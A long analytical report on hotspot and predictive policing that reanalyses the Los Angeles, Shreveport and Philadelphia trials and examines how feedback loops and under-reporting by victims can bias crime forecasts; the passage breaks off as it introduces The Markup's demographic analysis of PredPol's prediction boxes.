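*Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) is the largest review of such experiments. It covers 65 studies containing 78 tests, 62 of which reported noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. The average effect was small but statistically significant. It was smaller in the 27 studies that assigned places at random, which are more trustworthy. Only one of the 65 studies formally weighed costs against benefits.

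The size of the average effect depends on how researchers calculate it. The 2019 review used Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the usual variation among places. *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?* (Braga and Weisburd, 2020) argues that this measure is unsuitable for counts of crimes, because the result changes with the size of the places and the length of the period. It compares percentage changes instead. If crime falls from 100 to 80 in patrolled places and from 100 to 95 elsewhere, the relative reduction is 1 − 0.80/0.95, or about 16%.

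Braga and Weisburd's average for 60 tests was also 16%, by coincidence, while the older measure, Cohen's d, had implied about 8%. Their method gave 10.3% for 18 randomised experiments that another group had selected with stricter criteria, and this is probably the safer figure to expect. Braga and Weisburd had run several of the experiments, but they published their formula, and the new measure raised the estimates for a sound statistical reason. As of July 2026, the College of Policing's *Hot spots policing*, a summary for British police, also reported that randomised studies show smaller but still significant reductions.

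Besides patrol cars, these averages cover experiments with raids, traffic stops, cameras and problem-oriented policing, in which officers look for the cause of a cluster of crimes and try to remove it. Joshua Hinkle and colleagues separately reviewed 34 studies and estimated the reduction from problem-oriented policing at 33.8%. *Disorder policing to reduce crime* (Braga, Schnell and Welsh, 2024) found the largest reductions where police worked with residents or fixed the conditions behind the disorder, while aggressive enforcement against minor offences did not significantly reduce crime. A forecast gives officers a location and perhaps a type of crime, but they still choose how to respond, for example by getting a street lamp installed or by making arrests.

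It is also unclear how far results from a few dozen hotspots apply to a whole city. *More than meets the eye* (2025) compares seven years of violent crime in three large Texas cities, one of which ran a hotspot program for two years. When the program began, violent crime across that city fell substantially compared with the other two. The result is encouraging, but because only one city ran the program, other changes there at the same time could have contributed.

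### How long a visit's effect lasts

In 1995, Christopher Koper studied patrol dosage, the amount of police time spent in a place. He used the observers' records from Minneapolis to measure how long hotspots stayed free of disorder after officers left. Stops of more than about ten minutes worked better than driving through, and the benefit peaked at around 15 minutes. After that, an officer would do more good by moving to another hotspot.

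This pattern, known as the Koper curve, is the usual argument for short, repeated visits. Ratcliffe and colleagues caution that it may hold only for long-established hotspots, not the changing ones that forecasting programs try to find.

Officers in the Los Angeles trial stayed in a box for 20 minutes on average, but many visits were much shorter. Mohler and colleagues found that visit lengths followed an exponential distribution, so about 39% of visits would be expected to last less than ten minutes.

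Each box received about 31 minutes of patrol a day, roughly a thirtieth of what Philadelphia's foot patrol areas got on a working day. Mohler and colleagues thought many departments could realistically patrol each hotspot for one to two hours a day, given how many calls they have to answer.

The benefits of a longer program also fade. Ratcliffe and colleagues write that the success of hotspot patrols has a "short half-life", citing a follow-up of the Philadelphia foot patrols. To make the effect last, a department has to continue the patrols or change something about the place.

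### Whether crime moves elsewhere

The 2019 review found that crime in the streets around a patrolled hotspot was more likely to fall along with crime in the hotspot than to rise. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits. Critics of hotspot patrol have long argued that offenders simply go where the police are not. But offenders may not know exactly where the extra patrols stop, or the next street may not offer the same opportunities, such as parked cars to steal from.

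Yet offenders often say they would move. Summers and Rossmo, in a study described by Ratcliffe and colleagues, asked more than 130 offenders what they would do if two police cars drove past within a short time. About 63% said they would commit the crime at another time or place, and 23% said they would give up for the day. Offenders may not do what they say in an interview, but most experiments could miss some of this movement because they check only the streets next to the hotspot.

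Larger experiments have also found some evidence of displacement. In Bogotá, police roughly doubled their patrol time on hundreds of high-crime streets, and some property crime seems to have moved to neighbouring streets. That is a reason for caution, because PredPol was designed to predict burglary and car theft, which are property crimes. Overall, though, the evidence suggests that patrols do not merely move crime around.

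### How much a better map could add

The reduction in crime across a whole police division depends on how much of its crime falls in the boxes and how much of that crime the patrols prevent. In the silent test in Southwest Division, the program's boxes contained 4.7% of the relevant crimes and the analyst's contained 2.1%. If patrols prevented 16% of the crimes in the boxes, they would reduce the division's total of these crimes by 0.75% with the program's map (4.7% × 16%) and by 0.34% with the analyst's.

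The program's map would then prevent about 13 more crimes a year than the analyst's, in a division that has about 3,100 a year. The gain would be larger if patrols also deterred crime on nearby streets, or if officers spent longer in the boxes. But doubling a forecast's accuracy makes little difference to total crime when the boxes cover only 1.3% of the land.

An effect this small is also very hard to detect. A trial that counted every crime in the division would need about 900,000 crimes under each kind of map to have an 80% chance of finding a 0.4% difference, whereas the Los Angeles trial had about 2,000.

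### The Los Angeles trial

Mohler and colleagues ran their field trial in the Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department. Each day, officers received either the program's map or the analyst's, chosen at random. Together, the three divisions provided 510 days of data, 249 with the program's map and 261 with the analyst's. With either map, officers were told to "get in the box" when they had time.

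Officers spent an average of 617 minutes a day in the boxes when they had the program's map and 552 minutes when they had the analyst's. The difference could be due to chance.

The researchers then used regression, a method for estimating how one quantity changes with another, to relate each day's crime to patrol time:

crimes in the division that day = usual daily crimes without patrol + slope × minutes of patrol in the boxes

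They counted burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles in the whole division, not just in the boxes, so the patrols would not look successful if they only moved a thief from a box to another street in the division on the same day. The table shows the slopes they found.

| Map officers had | Slope (change in crimes per minute of patrol) | Standard error | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's | −0.00098 | 0.00043 | 0.022 |
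| Analyst's | −0.00047 | 0.00051 | 0.364 |

In the regression for the program's map, every 1,000 minutes of patrol is associated with about one fewer crime. At the average level of patrol, the researchers estimated 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division. The often-quoted 7.4% reduction is relative to the 58.17 crimes a week that the regression predicts if nobody patrolled the boxes.

The 7.4% figure compares patrol with no patrol, so it doesn't measure how much better the program was than the analyst. CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's register, rates the program "Promising" but misstates this comparison. It describes the 7.4% as a reduction per thousand minutes of patrol, compared with patrols based on the analysts' maps.

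The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 14%, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

### Problems with the 7.4% figure

The random draw determined which map officers received, but not how long they spent in the boxes, which depended mainly on how busy they were. Mohler and colleagues themselves conclude from the lengths of the stops that incoming calls controlled officers' free time. When there is more crime, officers answer more calls and have less time for the boxes, so patrol time can fall as crime rises even if patrols prevent nothing.

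Even a small effect of this kind could produce the published result. Suppose a division has 8.7 crimes on busy days, when officers spend 300 minutes in the boxes, and 8.1 crimes on quiet days, when they spend 900. The slope is −0.6/600, or −0.001, almost exactly what the researchers found with the program's map, although no patrol in this example has prevented a crime.

Seasonal changes could have a similar effect. Patrol time rose during the trial in Foothill and Southwest. The regression had no term for the date, so if crime was falling there over the same months for other reasons, that decline would have appeared as an effect of the patrols.

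The reduction of 4.3 crimes a week is also surprisingly large for the number of crimes in the boxes. On the 117 days when Southwest's officers had the analyst's map, 46 crimes happened in the boxes the program had picked, or about 2.8 a week, so preventing all of them would not have produced that reduction. Over the same number of days when officers had the program's map, 38 crimes happened in its boxes. That is about one fewer crime every two weeks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

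If the claimed reduction happened at all, most of it must therefore have happened outside the boxes. That would fit Mohler and colleagues' account of deterrence, because an offender who temporarily stops offending after seeing an officer commits no crimes anywhere. This is plausible for some offenders, but it would have to account for nearly nine-tenths of the claimed reduction.

### The program's map against the analyst's

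The random draw gave each map a similar mix of busy and quiet days, so busy days should distort both slopes by about the same amount. The gap between the slopes is therefore a fairer test of the software than either slope alone. The gap is 0.00051 crimes per minute (standard error 0.00067). If the two maps were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 44% of the time.

The program's effect did not differ significantly from the analyst's, although Mohler and colleagues stress that only the program's was statistically significant. They also point out that the program's slope was 2.1 times the analyst's, in line with its advantage of 1.4 to 2.2 times in the accuracy tests. That match could easily be a coincidence, because the analyst's slope is so uncertain that it could be zero or larger than the program's.

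A simpler comparison is to count the crimes on each kind of day, which avoids patrol time altogether.

| Division | Crimes on program days | Crimes per program day | Crimes on analyst days | Crimes per analyst day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 346 in 62 days | 5.58 | 347 in 62 days | 5.60 |
| North Hollywood | 611 in 70 days | 8.73 | 732 in 82 days | 8.93 |
| Southwest | 981 in 117 days | 8.38 | 986 in 117 days | 8.43 |

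The researchers excluded shifts that didn't have exactly twenty boxes. The Southwest analyst sometimes drew fewer, which reduced the published field-trial total for analyst days to 936. For those days, the table instead uses the total from the silent test of the program's boxes, which shouldn't have this problem. If the analysts in the other two divisions also drew too few boxes on some shifts, the totals for their days are too low, and the comparison is slightly unfair to the program.

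Overall, crime was about 1% lower on program days than on analyst days. Even if crimes are independent of one another, the uncertainty from chance alone runs from about 7% lower to 5% higher. This comparison follows the researchers' random assignment. It provides no good evidence that the program's map prevented more crime than the analyst's, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

Mohler and colleagues defend their choice to randomise days instead of places. They argue that no two neighbourhoods have quite the same crime or officers, whereas in their trial the same officers faced the same conditions under both maps. They thought a patrol's effect on the next day's crime was unlikely to matter much, because there was some evidence that a visit's effect lasts only about two hours, and because the random order would spread any leftover effect across both maps. For future trials they suggest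 randomising whole weeks or leaving gaps between test days.

This is a reasonable defence of the random assignment, but it doesn't apply to patrol time, which the researchers did not assign. The two-hour limit also makes the 7.4% harder to explain. At 617 minutes a day and 20 minutes a visit, officers made about 30 visits a day. If each visit protected a box while the officer was there and for two hours afterwards, the visits would have covered about 15% of the twenty boxes' active hours. Preventing all crime in the boxes during those hours would have reduced Southwest's total by less than 1%.

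The paper also projects savings of $17.3 million a year if the whole department used the program, and $8.2 million if it used analysts' maps instead. It describes these as savings to the police department, but the figures include losses to victims and costs to courts and offenders. The projection compares patrols with no patrols and depends on the same uncertain slopes.

### Shreveport

The police in Shreveport built their own forecasting model and tested it from June to December 2012. They grouped six districts by crime level and randomly assigned three to use the forecasts, according to RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014). The model used past crimes, calls about disorder, juvenile arrests and the season to estimate the chance of at least one property crime in the next month in each square 400 feet (about 120 metres) wide. The map showed squares with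 a 40% to 60% chance in orange and those above 60% in red.

The other three districts also ran special operations against property crime, but sent officers to places where crimes had recently clustered. As in Los Angeles, the study compared two ways of choosing places.

Property crime fell in both groups compared with the same seven months of 2011. Districts with the forecasts went from an average of 357.3 crimes to 317.7, and districts without them went from 324.0 to 300.3. The average drop was 16 crimes larger in the districts with forecasts, but the standard error was 53.6, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

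The Shreveport trial was too small to settle the question. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%, but RAND calculated that the trial's power was only about 10% to 30%. Crime in the forecast districts would have had to fall by about 30% for the trial to detect the drop reliably.

Staffing was another problem, as officers' overtime on the program fell from more than 1,100 hours a month from June to August to about 400 a month for the rest of the trial. RAND attributes the drop to holidays, illness, injuries and a lack of volunteers. The monthly meetings where commanders were supposed to agree on tactics never happened, so the districts used the map in different ways.

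In two districts under one command, pairs of officers patrolled the marked squares without having to answer routine calls. They asked people they stopped about local property crimes and canvassed neighbours after a burglary. In the remaining forecast district, officers worked alone, also answered calls, and concentrated on drugs and truancy.

In the first four months, property crime in the two districts with dedicated patrols was 35% lower relative to the comparison districts, a statistically significant difference. But RAND had not planned this analysis, and it warns that equally large gaps had opened between the same groups of districts in earlier years. Much of the difference came from September, after patrol hours had fallen by almost two-thirds. By November and December, crime in the two districts was up relative to the comparison districts.

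If the early reduction was real, the officers' work may explain it better than the maps do. The predicted squares changed little from month to month. After looking at new maps, officers in those two districts told RAND's researchers that they already knew where the hotspots were. They thought the program was valuable mainly because it gave them time to collect information and get to know residents.

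RAND also estimated that the forecast districts spent 6% to 10% less on these operations than the comparison districts. This counts as a saving only if both groups would have spent the same amount without the forecasts, which RAND thought likely but could not check.

### Philadelphia with HunchLab

The Philadelphia trial was designed to find out what police should do once they have a forecast. Ratcliffe and colleagues used HunchLab to select three 500-foot squares in each of 20 police districts every day, and randomly divided the districts into four groups of five:

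- In the control group, officers had no access to the forecasts.
- In the awareness group, officers heard about the squares at roll call and went there when they could.
- In the marked-car group, officers had the same briefing, and one marked police car also patrolled the squares.
- In the unmarked-car group, the additional car was unmarked, and its officers often wore plain clothes.

The researchers tested property crime first, from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. for 90 days in the summer of 2015. They then reassigned the districts at random and tested violent crime from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m. for 92 days that winter. Because officers had to drive through the surrounding streets to patrol a square, the researchers also counted crime in the adjacent squares. The table shows the differences from the control districts.

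| Group | Property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 11% higher | 56% higher |
| Unmarked car | 13% higher | 4% higher |
| Marked car | 31% lower | 24% higher |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For property crime with a marked car, the 95% interval ran from 73% lower to 78% higher, which is too wide to tell whether the cars reduced it. In the eight hours after the marked car left, the chance of a property crime was also about 40% lower (P = 0.072), so there was no obvious sign that crime had moved to later in the day.

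The main difficulty was that few crimes happened in the selected areas. The five control districts together had only 68 property crimes and 24 violent crimes in those areas during the two phases. A handful of robberies can therefore produce a large percentage change, so the 56% increase in violent crime in awareness districts is no reason to think that briefing officers causes violence. CrimeSolutions describes that increase as statistically significant, but Ratcliffe and colleagues report a P-value of 0.15. CrimeSolutions concluded that the experiment as a whole did not have its intended effects.

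The result for marked cars is consistent with deterrence, since offenders are more likely to notice a marked car than an unmarked one. It may also reflect how much patrol the squares received. Officers in awareness districts had to fit visits around their other work, while a dedicated car could spend most of its shift nearby. But dedicated cars sometimes broke down or left when their officers made an arrest. Researchers on 101 ride-alongs found that at least half of the dedicated cars were patrolling the target areas for only about three and a half hours of the eight-hour shift. The plain-clothes officers suspected that residents had learned to recognise their cars, which could have made the two kinds of patrol less different.

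At the National Academies workshop, Ratcliffe said the 31% reduction represented about three crimes over three months in three patrolled squares. A district's marked car was on duty for 720 hours in that time, so police used about 240 car-hours for each crime prevented, if the effect was real. The average control district had 98 property crimes during the same shifts, so preventing three would reduce the total by about 3%. The department paid nothing extra for the cars or most of the officers because it took them from other duties, but that may have slowed its response to calls elsewhere.

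Ratcliffe and colleagues had also required HunchLab to choose three squares in every district, even the quiet ones, and to vary its choices slightly at random. Without these restrictions, the same cars might have prevented more crime. But the control districts had no dedicated car in any hotspot, so even a clear success would not have shown that HunchLab chose better places than an analyst with a map of past crimes would have.

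Another trial, in Indianapolis, ranked places by the expected cost of crime and drug overdoses there. According to the review that Lee presented at the workshop, Carter and colleagues (2021) found a statistically significant drop in social cost of $38.60 for every 10.4 minutes of policing, or about $220 an hour. Like the 7.4% in Los Angeles, this figure depends on minutes of patrol, so it is reliable only if officers did not spend more time in those places on days that were already quiet.

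## How patrols change the data that drive the next forecast

A patrol can change a department's crime records as well as the crime itself. Officers in a prediction box may discover offences that nobody would have reported, which raises the count there. They may also deter a thief, which lowers it. The next forecast uses the new count, so patrols tend to return to boxes where officers discovered offences and move away from boxes where they deterred them.

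### Discovery and deterrence

The number of recorded incidents in a patrolled cell is roughly

records = reports without patrols × (1 − share prevented) + offences officers discover

Suppose residents of a cell would report 20 crimes a month without patrols. Patrols that prevent 10% of these crimes reduce the reports to 18. If officers also record one offence they discover themselves, the total is 19 and the cell looks slightly safer. If they record five, the total is 23 and the cell looks more dangerous, even though the patrols have reduced crime there.

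Which effect is larger depends mostly on the type of crime. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), about 80% of crime reports to police come from victims and witnesses, and about 6% from officers on the scene. Officers' share must be much higher for drug possession than for burglary. O'Neil wanted departments to drop nuisance crimes from the data because officers discover so many of them.

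Officers on some patrols discover almost no crime. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, cite a trial in Pittsburgh where officers made four arrests in 20,000 hotspot patrols. Serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hotspots and 24% in long-standing ones. Officers can record an offence without making an arrest, but these patrols probably still lowered the number of recorded crimes.

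Deterrence can also distort a forecast. Police in Fortaleza, Brazil, ran short, highly visible operations in which they stopped and inspected vehicles. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) estimates that an average operation cut violent crime at the site by 35%, but that the effect did not last after the police left. A forecast based on crime records from those hours could underestimate the risk when police are absent. Azavea hoped to reduce this problem by using other data.

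### Two areas with equal crime

Suppose areas A and B have the same amount of crime, but A starts with 60 recorded incidents and B with 40, perhaps because police patrolled A more last year. One patrol goes each day to the area with the higher count and records two offences there. After 30 days, A has 120 records and B still has 40, so A's share of the records has risen from 60% to 75%. Because the patrol never visits B, it doesn't find out that B has just as much crime.

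Now suppose a victim in each area also reports one crime a day. The table compares the results. Its last column shows A's share if the process continued indefinitely.

| Records the forecast uses | A after 30 days | B after 30 days | A's share | A's share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' discoveries only | 120 | 40 | 75% | 100% |
| Discoveries and victims' reports | 150 | 70 | 68% | 75% |
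| Victims' reports only | 90 | 70 | 56% | 50% |

Victims' reports weaken the feedback loop, but they do not correct the early error as long as the forecast also counts crimes that patrols discover. Area A gains three records a day and area B gains one, so A's share keeps moving away from the true 50%. If the department leaves out the crimes that patrols discover, the early error slowly fades.

Deterrence would reverse the loop. If officers discovered nothing and prevented half of the victim-reported crimes in the area they patrolled, A would gain half a record a day and B would gain one. A's lead of 20 would disappear after 40 days, and the patrol would then move back and forth between the two areas.

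### The Oakland simulation

In *To predict and serve?*, the best-known study of biased records in predictive policing, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published formula on Oakland police records of drug crime to see where it would have sent officers on each day of 2011.

Nobody has a full list of Oakland's drug crimes, so the researchers estimated where drug users lived. They built a synthetic population to match the city's demographics and applied results from the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to it. The estimated users were spread across the city roughly in line with population, but drug arrests were concentrated around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

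PredPol's formula flagged the places where police had already recorded the most drug crime. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in each group. The simulated patrols had not yet added any records, so this result does not depend on a feedback loop.

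Lum and Isaac then increased the number of crimes observed in each flagged square by 20% and added those crimes to the data for the program's later forecasts. The predicted crime rate in the flagged squares rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows how the program would respond if officers found more crime, but not how much more real officers would find.

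Critics objected that people do not always use drugs at home. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum's reply for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), cites research that most drug use happens indoors, often in a private home or at a party. It adds that about 65% of the Oakland incidents involved possession rather than selling. That is a reasonable defence of the estimates of drug use, but police are more likely to see drugs in the street. Some of the concentration in the records may reflect real street dealing, and the study can't show how much. HRDAG points out that the loop in the simulation does not depend on the estimates of drug use.

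PredPol objected that its program did not predict drug crime. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, responds with emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a lobbyist for the company told San Francisco police that it did. But few of the agencies in The Markup's files used the program to predict drug crime, and the Oakland results apply directly only to those agencies.

### The urn model

Ensign and Friedler used the Oakland data in a model that explains when a feedback loop takes over. They represent the crime records as an urn containing red balls for incidents in area A and black balls for incidents in area B. Each day, an officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour. The chance of patrolling an area therefore equals its share of recorded crime, so the officer doesn't always go to the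 area with the higher count.

When the areas have equal crime, A's share eventually settles at a random value that depends on the starting records. With 60 red balls and 40 black ones, this value follows a Beta(60, 40) distribution. Its average is 60%, and about 95% of the time it lies between 50% and 70%. The early error usually remains, but it does not grow on average.

The effect is more drastic when crime rates differ. If an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the model eventually sends every patrol to B. Suppose each area starts with 50 records. The next new record has a 0.11/(0.10 + 0.11), or 52.4%, chance of coming from B. B then receives slightly more patrols, which raises the chance that the following record also comes from B. Nothing corrects this, because an area without patrols produces no records.

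People often quote this result without saying how long it would take. If each area's records grow at their average rate, the factor by which B's records have grown equals the factor for A's raised to the power of 1.1. With one visit a day, B's share of the records would take more than 180 years to rise from 50% to 60%. The loop works much faster when the difference in crime is larger, or when the program discards old records, so each new one counts for more.

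In the Oakland version of the model, each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Ensign and Friedler compared the two areas with the most recorded drug crime, which started with 609 and 379 records. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols. After 1,000 simulated days in which officers' discoveries were the only new data, the first area was receiving almost all patrols.

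Adding victims' reports makes a large difference. Let x be A's eventual share of patrols, λ_A and λ_B the crime rates, and w_d and w_r the weights given to discovered and reported crimes, which add up to one. The model settles where

x = λ_A(w_d x + w_r) / [λ_A(w_d x + w_r) + λ_B(w_d(1 − x) + w_r)]

With equal weights and the rates for the two Oakland areas, 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, x is about 60%. Ensign and Friedler emphasise that this is still wrong, but it is off by only about three percentage points. If crime is equal in both areas, x is exactly 50%, so even a small number of accurate reports from victims would eventually correct the early error.

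The same reports could not correct it in the example above, where the patrol always went to the place with the higher count. PredPol and HunchLab selected the highest-ranked cells, so they were closer to that example than to the urn. A department can therefore weaken the loop by spreading patrols in proportion to risk, even if it keeps the same forecast.

### When a program amplifies chance

Some programs exaggerate small differences in the records. *Bias in algorithms* (2022), a report from the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights, simulated two districts with equal crime, where the first started with 20% of the patrols and the second with 80%. When patrols were assigned in proportion to recorded crime, the split stayed the same. A simple machine-learning method called naive Bayes sent every patrol to the second district within about 40 weeks.

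Even when the two districts started with equal patrols, the method eventually sent all the patrols to one district. In ten runs, each district received them all five times, and this took from 75 weeks to more than 400. Because the districts were identical, which one received the patrols depended only on chance.

FRA also tested an earthquake-style model like PredPol's on 25 neighbourhoods with equal crime, five of which started with 50% more recorded crime than the rest. After a simulated year, the model's estimates had risen for those five and fallen for the others. When some neighbourhoods actually had more crime and the starting records were accurate, the model still came to overestimate crime in the highest-ranked ones. Correcting old records would therefore not prevent overestimates if new patrols kept adding to those records.

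These results depend on FRA's assumption that a police visit makes officers five times as likely to detect a crime. That seems plausible for drug possession but far too high for burglary. FRA acknowledges that people in a real department would question a forecast that sent every officer to one district.

Newer simulations make similar assumptions. In *FairSense* (2025), police are more likely to discover incidents near predicted hotspots. Semsar and colleagues used real crime records from Baltimore but gave each officer a 50% chance of detecting any crime in the same neighbourhood. At that rate, three officers would detect 87.5% of crimes there, which no police force could do. Their simulation also ignored deterrence, so patrols added detected crimes to the data without preventing any.

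Within those limits, the Baltimore study lets us compare PredPol's formula with density maps of the past month and the past year. The match between patrols and crime across neighbourhoods became less even over time in all eight scenarios under PredPol's formula, in six under the monthly map and in three under the yearly map. Averaged over the 300 days, though, PredPol's formula gave the most even match of the three in six scenarios. A department that dropped the software and returned to a monthly map would still have a feedback loop, and its patrols might match crime less evenly.

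Patrols directed by PredPol's formula drifted mostly towards White neighbourhoods when the data covered all types of crime, but towards Black neighbourhoods when the data covered only aggravated assaults. So the feedback loop found in Oakland's drug records may not send patrols towards the same groups in other cities.

### Victims who don't call

PredPol's formula comes from earthquake research, where missing records are less of a problem. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* repeats the observation that "you have seismographs everywhere". Burglary records depend largely on victims calling the police, and some victims are much less likely to call than others.

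Akpinar and colleagues measured how far this could mislead a forecast that used no arrests or officer discoveries. They simulated six years of crime in Bogotá, using victimization and reporting rates from a survey of about 10,000 residents. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims in the previous half-year, and 13% to 33% of victims had told the police. They then trained an aftershock model on the reported crimes and, for each day, selected the 50 one-kilometre-wide cells that it ranked highest.

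The district of Usaquén had the highest share of victims and the lowest reporting rate, and the model gave it only 20% of the hotspots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, received 126% of its correct number. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as a cell in Kennedy before the model would select it. A moving average, a much simpler forecast, made similar mistakes, so the aftershock formula was not the cause.

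Akpinar and colleagues did not simulate patrols, so these errors would occur even if officers never discovered an offence. A feedback loop could add to them. FRA found that when two areas had nearly equal actual crime but one had more than double the reporting rate of the other, the area with less crime could end up with most of the patrols.

It is hard to know which neighbourhoods report a smaller share of their crime. A long-term American study cited by Isaac found that non-white victims were less likely to call the police. But Akpinar and colleagues cite research in which Black victims of assaults by Black offenders had the highest reporting rate of any racial pairing, at 44%. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites an analysis that linked neighbourhood poverty to lower reporting only among men. A department that assumed every poor or Black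 neighbourhood under-reported crime could easily adjust its forecast in the wrong direction.

Police can also change how willing people are to call them. Isaac describes a study of 26 large American cities in which a 10% increase in officers per resident was associated with a 1.54% increase in the reporting rate for household thefts. He also cites an estimate that Milwaukee's minority neighbourhoods made 22,200 fewer 911 calls after officers beat a man named Frank Jude. Policing can therefore affect even the data that come from victims' reports. If residents stop calling because they distrust the officers on their street, recorded burglary will fall there even if actual burglary does not.

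Analysts who choose patrol areas without software face the same problem. *Selection Neglect in Policing Decisions*, a registered experiment, tests whether people who pick neighbourhoods to patrol account for differences in reporting.

### Proposed corrections

The simplest correction is to leave out incidents that officers discovered. This removes the feedback loop in the urn model. It would exclude very little of the burglary data but most of the drug possession data, which is a good reason not to forecast drug possession this way.

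Ensign and Friedler propose a correction for departments that want to keep some of the offences officers discover in the forecast data. If 90% of patrols go to area A and 10% to area B, the department should randomly discard 90% of the offences officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. Suppose officers make 100 visits and find one offence each time. They record 90 offences in A and 10 in B, but after the correction, the forecast uses about nine from each. The department keeps all victims' reports in the data because they don't depend on where the patrol went.

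This throws away 82 of the 100 records. The alternative is to keep them all and divide each area's count by its share of patrols, which gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 10/0.1 = 100 for B.

Ensign and Friedler tested discarding records as a correction to PredPol's formula in 300 simulated years. The corrected split of patrols still fluctuated, but around the right value, whereas without the correction it varied wildly from run to run. They warn that the method may fail if officers' discoveries and victims' reports do not follow actual crime rates.

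Every area must also have some chance of a patrol, because a department can't adjust a count of discoveries in a cell where nobody has looked for any. PredPol's boxes rarely moved in Southwest Division, so officers might go months without an assigned visit to most other cells. A department would have to send some patrols to randomly chosen cells, which would leave fewer for the places with the highest predicted risk.

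FRA had some success with regularisation, a mathematical limit that stops a model from making extreme predictions. A limit that is too strict would make every area look alike. FRA also recommends raising reporting rates by making crime easier to report and building trust in the police. These measures would help victims whether or not the department used a forecast.

Correcting for victims who don't call is more difficult. Akpinar and colleagues tried dividing each cell's forecast by the reporting rate of its district. This gave most districts about the right number of hotspots, but often in the wrong cells. If victims in one cell happened to report none of its crimes, dividing by the district's rate could not show where those crimes had been. A full correction would require a separate survey in each of hundreds of small areas.

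*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas and flags areas whose patterns look unusual. The method does not estimate the missing crimes, but a department could use it to decide where to check its records or survey residents.

### Evidence from real departments

PredPol's main reply to these studies was that it relied on crimes reported by victims. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), two of whom were founders of the company, make this argument in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* They accept that a loop might still form, but say it would favour places where residents call the police. That is better than a loop driven by drug searches, though it would not help people in a district like Usaquén.

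Brantingham and colleagues also examined arrests during the Los Angeles trial. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the program's boxes as in the analysts' boxes, while total arrests in each division stayed about the same or fell slightly. They attribute the difference to the program's greater accuracy, because its boxes also had more crime.

| Division | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, program's boxes |
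|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 |

These rates show no sign that the program made officers quicker to arrest people. They are weaker evidence about whether officers discovered more offences, because the crime totals covered 226 types of offence and may have included offences that officers found themselves. If so, more discoveries would have raised both arrests and crimes and left the rate about the same.

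The Los Angeles forecasts left out drug crime, so drug arrests in a box had no effect on the next map. A department that loaded all its arrests into the program would have received about twice as many new records from the program's boxes as from the boxes analysts chose. The trial therefore supports the company's advice to leave out offences that depend on officers' discretion, but it can't be used to defend departments that ignored that advice.

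The Markup (2021) looked for an effect on arrests in 11 departments that used PredPol. In the predicted areas, arrest rates were the same on days with a prediction as on days without one. If officers had followed the forecasts and discovered many more offences, arrests should have risen on those days. But the officers may have ignored the forecasts, as they did in Plainfield. A forecast that nobody follows can't create a feedback loop, so the finding doesn't show what would happen in a department that used the software as intended.

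### What would show a loop

No study described here has followed a full loop in a real department, from forecast to patrol to new records to a changed forecast. A department could begin to look for one with its existing files if they show whether each incident was reported by a caller or discovered by an officer. It would run the same forecast twice, once with all the records and once without the incidents officers discovered. If the forecast boxes hardly changed, those incidents could not be having much effect on where patrols went.

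If the boxes did change, the department would need to test whether its patrols were the cause. It could take the 40 highest-ranked cells, send patrols to a random 20 and log every visit. If patrols were only uncovering more crime, officer-discovered incidents would rise in the patrolled cells without a matching rise in victims' reports, and those cells would then rank higher in later forecasts. If patrols were deterring crime, victims' reports would fall in those cells. Reports could also fall because residents had stopped calling, so the department could survey people in both groups of cells about crimes they had suffered.

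Outside researchers can seldom get even the basic records. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights found that EU countries rarely release crime data with the place, time and type of each incident, and that companies treat their algorithms as trade secrets. In the United States, The Markup filed more than 100 public records requests. Only one department supplied more than a few days of data on when officers responded to predictions, and those data were so sparse that the reporters doubted their accuracy.

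## Who lives in the predicted zones and what patrols mean for them

The Markup could find out little about what officers did in PredPol's boxes, but it had unusually good data on where the boxes were. Its partner Gizmodo had followed a link on the Los Angeles police website to a cloud storage site that PredPol had left without a password. By January 2021, the reporters had copied 7.8 million predictions for 70 customers, including one predicting oil theft in Venezuela and another predicting protests in Bahrain. They kept the 5.9 million predictions that 38 American police agencies had received while using the software. These agencies policed more than one in 33 US residents.

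### Where the boxes fell

To see who lived near the boxes, the reporters used census block groups, which had about 1,600 residents on average and were the smallest areas with recent figures for race and income. In each jurisdiction, they ranked the block groups by number of predictions and took the top 5% and the bottom 5%. The table shows the number of jurisdictions, out of 38, where each demographic group made up a larger share of the population in these areas than in the jurisdiction overall.

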